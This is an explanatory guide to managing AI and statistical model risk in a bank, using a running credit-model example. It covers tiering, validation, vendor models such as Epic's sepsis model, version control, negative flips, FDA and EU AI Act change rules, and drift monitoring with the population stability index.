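| Materiality | High | Moderate | Low |
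| Inherent risk | High: thousands of parameters, no outcomes for refused applicants | Low: the bank sees within weeks who responded | Moderate: complex language technology, no agreed right answers |
| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Checks before use | Full validation by people who did not build it | A shorter review and a trial mailing | A register entry and a trial by a few employees |
| Checks during use | Monthly monitoring and a yearly review | A check after each mailing | A watch for new uses |

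The bank needs to watch for new uses because a tool's tier depends on how it is used, not on its technology. If loan officers start asking the search tool which applicants qualify for an exception, it begins to affect who gets credit and has to move to a higher tier. If the tool also generates new text in its answers, it counts as generative AI and falls outside the April guidance, but the bank can keep it in the same register.

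The agencies' terms work less well for decisions that cost the bank little. Suppose the bank uses a model to sort the applications for 200 jobs a year. The model plays no part in lending and serves no regulatory purpose, so the bank could reasonably call it immaterial under the guidance, but the EU AI Act classes such a model as high-risk. A simple remedy is for the bank to put any model that helps to make a consequential decision in tier 1, whatever its exposure. It could also measure exposure in people, not only dollars. For example, at the error rates from the earlier batch of 1,000 applicants, the credit model turns away about 7,000 people a year who would have repaid.

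Model owners usually have a reason to want a low tier, because a high one brings work and delay. The federal inventories suggest how a use can end up in a lower tier. A use counts as high-impact only if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. FedScoop reported that agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then ruled them out, often on the ground that AI was not the principal basis. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as risky under the broader 2024 test but not in 2025, and eight that were flagged in 2025 but not in 2024. Agencies gave the same reason for more than half of the 32 they stopped flagging.

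Some of these decisions may be right, since the test had changed. But Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories at Brookings, called the new definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis for one. The SBA's managers had decided that their fraud pilot, which could flag people's loans as fraudulent, was not high-impact. The inspector general disagreed. A bank can limit such disputes by having someone other than the model's owner confirm the tier, and by recording the reason in the register, where an auditor can question it.

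### Tiers for agents

The tiers above sort models partly by complexity, which adds to inherent risk. For generative systems and agents, the OCC offers its examiners an illustrative tiering method that gives complexity much less weight. A bank may classify a use by the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how far the system acts in place of a person.

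Morrison Foerster list the factors a bank could consider. Besides consequences, reversibility and autonomy, these factors include how sensitive the data is, whether the bank can explain the output, what permissions the system has, and what other systems depend on it.

At first, the bank's letter-drafting system writes drafts that an employee reads and sends. The bank then lets it send letters itself, so a wrong reason for a refusal reaches the applicant before anyone can correct it. Later, the bank also lets it reopen applications and change decisions. The underlying language model stays the same, so an assessment of its complexity would give the same result each time. Under the OCC's principle, however, the system would probably rise a tier with each new permission. The bank therefore has to reassess an agent whenever somebody widens its access, even if the model has not changed.

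### Validating the credit model

Validation begins with the purpose stated in the register, because a model that is sound for one use can be useless for another. The validator of the bank's credit model first examines its *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense for that purpose.

A validator reviewing a bank's credit model might start with the label, which records whether a borrower fell 90 days behind within a year. Many of the bank's loans last three years, so a borrower who stops paying in month 14 counts as a success. She then checks that every feature was available on the day of application. If the training records include a bureau file from a later date, the model was trained on information that will not be available when the bank uses it for real decisions. She also checks how the code handles blanks, and whether a longer record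 of missed payments ever lowers the predicted risk.

A model with thousands of fitted parameters may have no theory to check it against. The agencies accept that other assessments may be more practical for such models, including measuring which inputs drive the output and comparing the model with another one. The validator could fit a much simpler model to the same records. If the simpler model ranks applicants almost as well, she can ask what the bank gains from the complicated one.

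The second part of validation, *outcomes analysis*, compares the model's predictions with what happened. The team trained the model on applications from 2022 and 2023, holding back a fifth of them as test data, but both groups of applicants applied in the same economy. So the validator also tests the model on loans from the second half of 2024, whose first-year outcomes were complete by the end of 2025.

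One of the two things she measures is how well the model ranks people by risk. A common measure of this is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. If the AUC is 0.78 on the held-back records and 0.75 on the later loans, the bank might accept the small fall.

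She also measures *calibration*, which is whether the predicted risks match the actual rates. The model predicted that 5% of the later borrowers would default, but 6.5% did. If every score is too low by the same proportion, an applicant who scores 8% has a real risk of 10.4%, and the bank lends to her despite its policy of refusing anyone at 10% or above. The data scientists can correct this by multiplying every score by 1.3, without changing the ranking or the AUC. But if the threshold stays at 10%, the bank would then refuse everyone whose old score was about 7.7% or more. The owner has to decide whether to accept the extra refusals or raise the threshold.

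The validator needs enough loans for these comparisons to be reliable. With only 500 later loans and 40 defaults, she would measure a default rate of 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 11%. These loans also went only to people an earlier model had accepted, and Kozodoi and colleagues showed that this can make a credit model look much safer than it is.

The validator should also document where the model is reliable. She might find few past borrowers with short credit histories and conclude that the scores for such applicants are little better than guesses. She might also limit the model to loans of up to $25,000 because the bank has made few larger ones. The agencies warn that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if the bank misuses it, and that a new use calls for further analysis.

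The bank can then approve the model, reject it or approve it with conditions. Here it approves the model after the data scientists correct the scores, on the condition that an employee reviews refusals of people with short credit histories. The approval covers only the version that the validator examined, and later changes may need their own validation.

### Using a model before validation is finished

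Validation normally comes before first use. The agencies allow exceptions, such as an urgent business need, when a bank may start using a model while validation continues. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people who rely on the model about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

Suppose the credit bureau withdraws one of the model's main inputs at two weeks' notice. The data scientists fit a replacement in a week, but a proper test would take two months. The bank could use the replacement for loans of up to $5,000 and send larger applications to loan officers. The cap limits what the bank can lose but doesn't protect reliable applicants whom the new model wrongly refuses, so an employee should also check a sample of the refusals. The agencies set no time limit on such arrangements. If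 the bank does not put an expiry date in the register, a temporary model can easily become a permanent one that nobody has validated.

### Effective challenge and independence

The agencies define *effective challenge* as critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have the standing to get a model changed. A validator who spots the problem with short credit histories but cannot delay the launch does not provide effective challenge, even if her report is good.

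The agencies have changed their position on how a bank secures this independence. Their 2011 text strongly emphasised structure, including separate reporting lines and suitable incentives, as Management Solutions explains in its comparison of the old and new texts. The 2026 text prioritises rigour instead.

There are good reasons for the change. A separate department can be independent and still do poor work, particularly if its staff have never built a credit model and only check that the listed documents exist. A small lender may have only three data scientists, and the one who did not work on a model may be the best person to review it. A validator from another company could cost more and know less about the business.

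Reporting lines have the advantage of being easy for other people to check. An auditor can see in minutes whether the validator reports to the person whose bonus depends on the launch. To judge the rigour of a review, the auditor needs another expert to read it closely, which tends to happen only after a failure. Pressure from a shared boss is also hard to detect, because it may show only in the questions the reviewer did not ask. The agencies still want banks to deal with conflicts of interest, such as misaligned incentives between the groups that develop and validate models.

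A lender without a separate validation department should at least be able to show that its validation is rigorous. It could record what each validation found and what the builders changed as a result. If ten reviews in a row led to no changes, either the models were unusually good or the reviewers were not thorough enough. For a tier 1 model, separate reporting lines seem worth the cost if the lender is large enough to have them.

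### Validating a bought model

A vendor may refuse to reveal a model's code, training data or method. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge this but still apply the same principles to bought models. A bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or an outside party validate the model, and keep comparing the output with real outcomes. If the vendor has adapted the model for the bank, the bank should also document and justify the changes.

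The bank can do much of this without seeing inside the model. It can send the vendor 20,000 old applications, with the data as it stood on the day each person applied, and compare the scores with the borrowers' later repayment records. It can change one input at a time to see how the score moves. It can also test whether the bought model predicts better than a simple one that its own staff fit in an afternoon. The bank should ask which years and which kinds of borrower the training data covered, because the test will overstate the model's accuracy if the vendor trained it on the same loans. The best time to get these answers, and the right to run these tests, is before the bank signs the contract.

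Even so, some faults will remain hidden. The bank cannot inspect how the code handles a rare kind of record, and it may never learn that a feature is a proxy for something the law forbids it to use. It can limit what the model decides or, for a tier 1 use, choose another product.

A bought model can perform far worse than its developer's figures suggest, as happened with a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, sold the model to hospitals. Hundreds of US hospitals used it, although there was little independent evidence about how well it worked. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and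 October 2019, comparing its scores with which patients developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total), but only about one in eight of these involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged.

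Timing accounts for much of the gap. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, close to Epic's figures. But an alert after sepsis has begun is much less useful. The study covered one hospital, and its definition of sepsis differed from Epic's, so it could not show how the model performed elsewhere. Epic disputed the findings and said the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on.

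In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and begun recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024 *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, by another Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, found that the original model did little or no better than chance on scores from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Much of the model's accuracy apparently came from signs that doctors were already acting, such as the tests they had ordered. A bank would make a similar mistake if it tested a bought credit score on files that the bureau had updated after the borrowers stopped paying.

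## Versioning and control of changes

A validator approves one version of a model, and the bank will probably replace that version within a year or two. Suppose that in June 2026 the bank in the running example used version 3.2 of its credit model and refused the woman who scored 12%. She complains in November, when version 3.3 is in use and the credit bureau has updated her file. To find out whether the refusal was right, the bank has to put her June data through version 3.2. If it instead puts her updated data through version 3.3 and gets 9%, it cannot tell whether the difference comes from a change in her finances, the new version or a mistake in June.

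### What makes up a version

The bank needs the trained model and the code around it to re-run a single decision. To find out why the model behaves as it does, the bank also needs the records the model was trained on.

| Part | What the bank keeps | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The exact revision of the training, feature and decision code | A later fix changes how the code treats blanks, so the old score no longer comes out |
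| Training data | A frozen, dated copy | The bureau has since corrected its files, so nobody can check whether a faulty batch of records distorted the model |
| Feature definitions | The formula and source of each input | "Months since last missed payment" once ran to the application date and now runs to the date of the bureau file |
| Parameters | The saved file of fitted numbers | Retraining produces a similar model, but some borderline applicants get a different answer |
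| Software environment | The version of every software library | A new library version handles missing values differently |
| Threshold | The value and the dates it applied | The bank knows that she scored 12% but not whether 12% was then low enough for a loan |
| Prompt and retrieval sources, for a language model | The full instructions, the model's version and settings, and copies of any documents the system looked up | The bank has rewritten its policy manual, so nobody can tell which passage a letter relied on |

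If a bank keeps all the relevant parts, its credit model should give an applicant the same score again. A language model may word a letter to the applicant differently even with identical inputs, so the bank also has to keep the letter itself.

Researchers who try to repeat published machine learning results often find that parts are missing. *ReproBridge* (2026) lists common problems, including incompatible software packages, uncertainty about the original settings, broken data-loading code and unstated steps between a model's output and its reported score. People who solve these problems often leave the solutions in conversations or command histories, so the next person has to start again. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), which examined 640 papers, notes that even shared code may lack instructions for preparing the data.

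*From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites a large analysis in which only 14.03% of repeated scores exactly matched the originals and 59.2% were worse. About two-thirds of the mismatches were therefore worse, compared with the roughly half expected from random error. Some of the original scores may have been too favourable, or the teams that repeated the work may have been less skilled with the methods.

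These figures come from published research, and a bank's own record could be better or worse. The bank has a clear advantage because it already holds its code and data, while *Position* (2026) describes researchers' frequent failure to release theirs as the more prominent obstacle. The bank could test its archive by asking a data scientist who did not build the model to re-run 100 old decisions without help from those who did.

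### The decision log

An archive of versions is little use if the bank does not know which version produced a decision. A *decision log* is a record that software writes automatically for each decision. For the woman refused in June, it would contain the time, the model version, the value of every feature, the score, the threshold, the decision and the reasons in her letter. It would also name any employee who reviewed or changed the result. The log has to hold the feature values themselves, because a link to her bureau file would lead to the updated file.

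The log also lets the bank find everyone affected by a fault. If a data feed delivered blanks for five days in June, the bank can list the roughly 700 people who applied on those days and score them again.

In the EU, logging will also be a legal duty for credit models once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. *Article 12* requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, so a lender has to decide for itself what to log. Two technical standards should eventually help, but neither was final when Smith (2026) described them in *Two standards, one architecture* in June.

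A complete technical log may still miss the cause of a bad decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system and oversee it, which a log of inputs, outputs and versions does not capture. The bank's log might show that an employee confirmed a refusal, but not whether she opened the file. The bank could also record which documents she viewed and whether she changed anything, but this would mean collecting more data about its staff.

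### Releasing a new version

Suppose the data scientists have retrained the credit model on more recent loans to produce version 3.3. They first run it and the version it would replace on the same past loans, using only loans that neither was trained on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, recommends in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) that manufacturers test each modified version against the original as well as the version before it. Otherwise small losses can add up. If each release is allowed to be half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, accuracy could fall by five points over ten releases without any of them failing its test.

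The bank then runs version 3.3 *in shadow*. For four weeks both versions score every new application, about 3,800 in total, but the bank uses only version 3.2's scores to make decisions. This can reveal problems that don't show up in old data, such as a feature that was complete in the training records but often arrives too late for a live decision. Staff can also read a sample of the applications on which the versions disagree. A shadow run cannot show which version was right about those applications, because nobody knows yet who will repay.

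Next, the owner and the validator review the results and decide whether to approve the release. The bank records who approved it, on what evidence, and what would make it reverse the release. The bank might then use version 3.3 for a random 5% of applicants, later for 25%, and finally for everyone. A gradual release limits the number of people harmed by a serious fault, but until it is complete, two people with identical finances can get different decisions on the same day. The release period is also too short to measure defaults, so the bank has to rely on early signs such as refusal rates, complaints and missed first payments.

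Finally, the bank has to keep version 3.2 in working order, including its feature code and data feeds, so that it can switch back. It should decide beforehand when to do so, for example if refusals rise three percentage points above the rate in the shadow run. Switching back protects only later applicants, so the bank still has to use the log to find the people whom version 3.3 wrongly refused and offer them a new decision.

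### Negative flips

A new version can be more accurate overall and still get some cases wrong that the old one got right. Each such case is a *negative flip*. Suppose the bank tests both versions on 10,000 past loans whose outcomes it knows. A version is right if it would have approved a borrower who repaid or refused one who defaulted.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
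| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, a net gain of 200 cases from 500 corrections and 300 negative flips. The percentages would be the same with 200 corrections and no flips, or with 1,000 corrections and 800 flips. The bank can only tell these apart by comparing the versions case by case.

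*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the *negative flip rate* as the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by only the cases the old version got right. If the old version got 9,000 of 10,000 cases right and the new version gets 300 of those wrong, the rate is 3% under the first definition and 3.3% under the second. A reviewer comparing two reports should check which definition each one uses.

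The reviewer should then ask who the 300 people are and what the new version would have done to them. Perhaps 240 repaid their loans but would now be refused, while 60 defaulted and would still get loans. If 90 of the 240 are self-employed, although only 8% of applicants are, the new version probably misjudges that group. The data scientists might find that version 3.3 gives too much weight to regular monthly income.

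She should also ask how many of the flips are arbitrary. Training usually involves some random choices, so the data scientists can train version 3.3 twice on the same data and compare the results. If the two copies disagree with each other almost as often as they disagree with version 3.2, many of the flips probably involve borderline applicants whose result depends on chance. That would be evidence against a systematic fault, but it would also mean the bank is refusing some people for no good reason. The bank could send applicants near the threshold to a loan officer.

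Developers can try to reduce negative flips during training. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that simply retraining on the old and new data together leads to a high negative flip rate. It proposes combining the parameters of the old and new models instead. This method was designed for neural networks, so it would not transfer directly to a credit model built from decision trees.

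Predicting which cases will flip is harder. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no signal that reliably predicted this across language model updates. An organisation therefore has to run both versions on its own cases.

### Which changes need fresh validation

The amount of code that changes is a poor guide to how much checking a new version needs. Retraining on new data usually alters every parameter, but the purpose, features and method stay the same. The validator therefore doesn't have to repeat the full design review, but she does have to check the new data, accuracy, calibration and negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong), because a year of unusual economic conditions could have distorted the model.

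A new threshold leaves every score unchanged, but it can affect more people than retraining does, as happened with the earlier cut from 10% to 6%. If the bank raises the threshold to 15%, it will have few recent outcomes to show whether scores between 10% and 15% are accurate, because it has been refusing those applicants. It could start with small loans in that range. Whether the bank raises or lowers the threshold, the owner should approve the change, and the bank should check which groups gain or lose.

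If a model is put to a new use without any technical change, ordinary change control would miss it because there is no software release. Suppose the bank starts to set interest rates with the credit model, a use that its register rules out. The earlier validation would not be enough, because setting rates requires accurate risk estimates for everyone who gets a loan, whereas approving or refusing people mainly requires accuracy near the threshold.

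The bank can agree in advance which changes are routine. It might let the owner release a retrained version if the AUC falls by no more than 0.01, predicted and actual default rates differ by less than half a percentage point, and negative flips stay below 2% in every large group. Any other version, including version 3.3 with its 3% of negative flips, would go back to the validator.

### The FDA's change control plans

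In US medical device regulation, a manufacturer can use a *predetermined change control plan* to get planned changes authorised together with the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA normally judges a device as it is at one point in time and often requires a new application for a significant change, which suits a hip implant better than a model that its maker wants to retrain. The FDA issued final guidance on change control plans in December 2024 and a new edition in August 2025.

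A plan has three parts. The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what results the new version must achieve. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. If a new version fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release that version.

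The changes must also stay within the device's intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer may retrain it to reduce false alarms if the plan provides for this. But if the retrained model predicts instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to market it for that purpose. In another example, a manufacturer makes a planned change to ventilator software but tests it against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The manufacturer would also have to apply for a new authorisation in this case.

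Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated under such a plan. The first version used only chest scans, and the second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The second version detected 44.6% of those 83, up from 41.0% with the first, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%.

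The two versions disagreed on only ten patients. The published percentages imply that the new version corrected eight errors and made two new ones, which is too few changes to show that it is better. The researchers aimed only to show that it was not much worse, by ruling out a loss of more than 10 percentage points on either measure. That margin is generous for software that already misses more than half of cases. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve. The company kept the first version in service for patients without a lung capacity measurement, who made up 29 of the 300.

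Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found them in only 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share, 28 of 168, among devices from 2024. The reasons for the low use are unclear. One limit of the plans is that a manufacturer has to foresee a change to include it, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes is often impossible for innovative AI devices. That reform would bring the plans into EU device law. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published shared, non-binding principles for the plans in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control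 Plans*.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* is a change to a high-risk system, made after it goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. The change must also affect that compliance or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. The provider must then assess the system again. EU product guidance suggests that the provider need not repeat tests on parts the change does not affect, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

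CERRE uses the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds in their attendance records and adds a tool that analyses video. These changes are probably a substantial modification, because they alter the system's purpose, data and functions.

Other changes in the example are harder to classify, such as retraining the system on the last 12 months of applications, lowering the score needed for the shortlist, or using the system for all the retailer's vacancies. The classification depends largely on whether the first assessment anticipated the change. If two lenders retrained the same credit model in the same way, only the one that had not planned for it might need a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after launch, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined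 in advance and documented.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed such plans must be. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. A provider therefore has a reason to describe its future changes broadly. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, but nobody outside the company has to approve a plan for a credit model. A lender that wants its plan to withstand later scrutiny would do better to set numerical limits, like those for retraining above, than to write that it will "update the model periodically".

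Even a well-planned change can disrupt other systems that use the model's output. CERRE describes a hospital where one model estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to adjust how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. An update may improve the first model and stay within its plan, yet cause the second to miss patients who are deteriorating. The bank should therefore test version 3.3 of the credit model with the systems listed in its register entry before release.

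## Monitoring a model in use

Suppose version 3.3 of the credit model passes its tests and now decides every application at the bank. Those tests used past loans and a four-week shadow run, so the bank cannot tell from them how the model will perform if the economy, the applicants or the data change. The bank therefore has to keep checking the model after release, although the evidence it most wants will take the longest to arrive.

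### What the bank can watch

| Signal | When the bank sees it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank or impossible inputs | Same day | A broken data feed | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Spread of each input | Within weeks | New kinds of applicant, or a changed data source | A change in how reliably the same people repay |
| Spread of scores, and the refusal rate | Within weeks | A shift large enough to alter decisions | Shifts in two inputs that cancel out |
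| Complaints and staff overrides | Weeks to months | Wrong refusals that somebody noticed | Applicants who quietly go to another lender |
| Missed early payments | One to three months | Fraud and badly wrong scores | Borrowers who fall behind later |
| Defaults within a year | A year or more | Accuracy and calibration among borrowers | Everyone the bank refused |

The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies want monitoring to account for changes in a bank's products, clients, data and markets. They set no numerical limits, and how often a bank reports depends on how material the model is and how often new data arrives. This bank could look for blanks daily, and check the refusal rate weekly and the rest monthly. It should also split the figures by loan type, sales channel and applicant group, because a steady average can hide a sharp decline in a single type, channel or group.

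### Changed inputs and changed relations

The two kinds of drift can look identical in the bank's accounts. Suppose that 70% of borrowers own their homes and 30% rent, and that the model correctly predicts that 4% of owners and 8% of renters will default. The overall default rate is 5.2%. The bank then advertises on a rental website, and renters become half of its borrowers. The default rate rises to 6.0%, but the model's average prediction rises with it, because only the inputs have changed and the predictions for each group are still correct.

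Now suppose the mix of borrowers stays the same, but rents rise so much that 11% of renters default. The overall default rate rises to 6.1%, while the model still predicts 5.2%. The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If the application form does not ask about rent, no check on the inputs will reveal the change.

In the first case, the bank only has to decide whether it wants the extra risk. In the second, its scores for renters are too low and somebody has to correct them.

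A change in inputs can still reduce accuracy if it brings in more people for whom the model predicts poorly. The validator found that scores for applicants with short credit histories were little better than guesses. If the share of such applicants rose from 5% to 20%, the model would be less accurate overall, even though nobody's chance of repaying had changed.

### The population stability index

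Banks most often measure a change in inputs or scores with the *population stability index* (PSI). The data scientists sort applicants into bins and compare each bin's share of applicants now with its share when they built the model. If e is the share expected and a the share observed, then

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the bins and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero when every share matches and grows as the shares move apart. Suppose the bank used four bins of predicted risk, each with 25% of applicants at first.

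| Predicted risk | Expected (e) | Observed (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.228 |

The shares in the lowest and highest bins both changed by 15 percentage points, but the highest bin contributes almost twice as much because its share fell by more than half.

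By custom, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the bank needs a new model. The result of 0.23 falls just short of the top level. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cut-offs to Lewis, who named the index in 1994, and call them arbitrary because they ignore the number of applicants and bins. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, object that banks use the cut-offs without regard to how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

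Potgieter and colleagues simulated the problem. With 50 applicants in ten bins and no real change, the PSI reached 0.25 in about 24% of trials, which is a clear fault. With 500 applicants and a moderate real change, it almost never reached 0.25. That result is more debatable, because the simulated change had a true PSI of only 0.1, and whether a change of that size justifies rebuilding a model is a business judgement.

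This bank receives about 4,200 applications a month, so chance has little effect on its overall PSI. With four bins, chance alone would produce an average PSI below 0.001. But a monthly PSI for one small branch could regularly set off false alarms. The bank also has to avoid empty bins, which make the PSI infinite.

Ordinary significance tests have the opposite weakness. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the example of 100,000 customers whose male share moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test finds this change statistically significant, although few lenders would care about it. They suggest a simpler measure, the *overlap*, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. In the earlier four-bin example, the overlap is 25 + 25 + 20 + 10, or 80%, so a fifth of applicants would have to change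 bins to restore the old pattern. Potgieter and colleagues instead propose that the bank decide beforehand how large a shift it can tolerate, such as five percentage points in any bin, and test whether the real shift exceeds that.

None of these measures shows whether the model has become less accurate. In the worked example, applicants moved towards low risk, perhaps because the bank had advertised to its savings customers, and the model may still score them accurately. The PSI would also be 0.23 if the observed shares were reversed, with 10% in the lowest-risk bin and 40% in the highest.

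du Pisanie and colleagues describe a more awkward case. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for a marketing campaign. Each check counts as a credit enquiry, so a model that treats recent enquiries as a warning sign now rates everybody as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. An analyst could see the same PSI after a real influx of risky applicants, and would have to investigate to tell the two apart. A low PSI for the scores is not proof of stability either, because one input may push them up while another pushes them down.

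### Outcomes that are late or missing

The bank measures accuracy directly by comparing predicted with actual defaults. A month's lending, about 3,300 loans, is enough for a reliable comparison. If the model correctly predicts an average risk of 5%, chance alone would push the default rate above 6% in fewer than one month in a hundred.

The delay is harder to overcome. By the time the bank has a full year of results for the first loans under a new version, it has decided another 50,000 applications. It can spot problems earlier by comparing new loans with previous ones at the same age. If 1.5% of July's borrowers are 30 days behind after three months, compared with the usual 0.9%, something has probably changed. This evidence is weaker than a default rate because many people who miss an early payment recover, and some people pay on time for months before they default.

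For the people it refused, the bank will not see any repayments, early or late. It has four partial remedies:

- **Lend to a few of them at random.** The bank refuses about 10,000 people a year. If it approved a random 200 of them for loans of up to $2,000, about 60 would default at the rate in the earlier batch of 1,000, at a cost of up to $120,000. The measured default rate would be accurate to within about six percentage points. The bank would also be lending to people it expects to struggle, which is a reason to keep the loans small and exclude the highest scores.
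- **Look for loans elsewhere.** Where the law allows, a credit bureau can report how refused applicants repaid other lenders. This covers only those who found another loan, perhaps on different terms.
- **Follow the overrides.** Loan officers approve some applicants the model would have refused. The officers chose them for a reason, so they probably repay better than the rest.
- **Estimate statistically.** Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error with a method that also used refused applicants, but any such method depends on assumptions the bank cannot fully check without real outcomes.

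Random lending gives the strongest evidence because neither the model nor an employee chooses who gets the loans. Even a small trial near the threshold would show the bank whether it is turning away many people who would repay.

Acting on a score can also distort the outcomes. *Beyond P-Values* (2026), a paper on AI in health care, warns that drift may worsen as clinicians adapt to a model's output. A bank could have the same problem if it phoned its riskiest borrowers to offer easier payment dates. Some who would have defaulted would then repay, and the model would seem to have overstated their risk. If the data scientists lowered the scores to match, the bank would stop phoning them and the defaults would return.

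### How quickly models decay

There is no general rate of decay that the bank could use to decide when to retrain. Some recent research comes from medicine, where the causes of decay differ but a few have close equivalents in lending. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict suicide risk from health records. They used records from 2005 to 2021 from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and records from Duke University's health system.

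During that period US hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes, and the pandemic changed patterns of care. A credit bureau that redefines a missed payment could disrupt a lender's model in the same way. Xiong and colleagues combined older models with a small amount of current data to build a set of models that might fit future patients. They then chose the model with the best worst-case performance across that set. They report that this model was more stable through both disruptions without retraining on later data. This suggests developers can prepare for some drift, but it does not show how long a credit model would last.

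A single accuracy figure can also hide a decline in a model's performance. *Beyond P-Values* argues that hospitals should report how calibration changes over time, including how long each bad period lasted and how severe it was. A credit model that overstated risk by 20% for six months and understated it by 20% for the next six could look well calibrated over the year. The bank would have refused reliable applicants in the first half and made loans it should have refused in the second.

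The bank can measure a model's decay on its own records. It could train a model on loans from 2018, leave it unchanged, and test it on loans from each later year. If the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk, fell from 0.78 to 0.76 over three years and then to 0.71 in the fourth, retraining once a year would have been enough for the first three years but too slow in the fourth. The bank would then need alarms to detect sudden drops as well as a regular retraining schedule.

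### From alarm to action

The bank should set its alarm levels before release, when there are no poor results that staff might want to explain away. These are invented levels for the credit model.

| Measure | Investigate at | Restrict or suspend at |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks in a main input, daily | 2% of applications | 10% |
| Refusal rate, weekly | 3 points from normal | 8 points from normal |
| PSI of the scores, monthly | 0.10 | No automatic limit |
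| Borrowers 30 days behind after three months | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Defaults within a year, where the model predicted 5% | 6% | 7.5% |

The PSI has no automatic limit because a high value may be harmless. Too many false alarms may also lead staff to dismiss real ones. If the bank checks 40 inputs every month and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will investigate about five false alarms a year from the inputs alone.

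Suppose that early in November the monthly report shows the 1.5% figure for July's borrowers. The alert goes to the head of consumer lending, who owns the model, rather than to a shared mailbox, where each person might leave it for someone else to read. She has five working days to record a cause or take the matter to the bank's risk committee.

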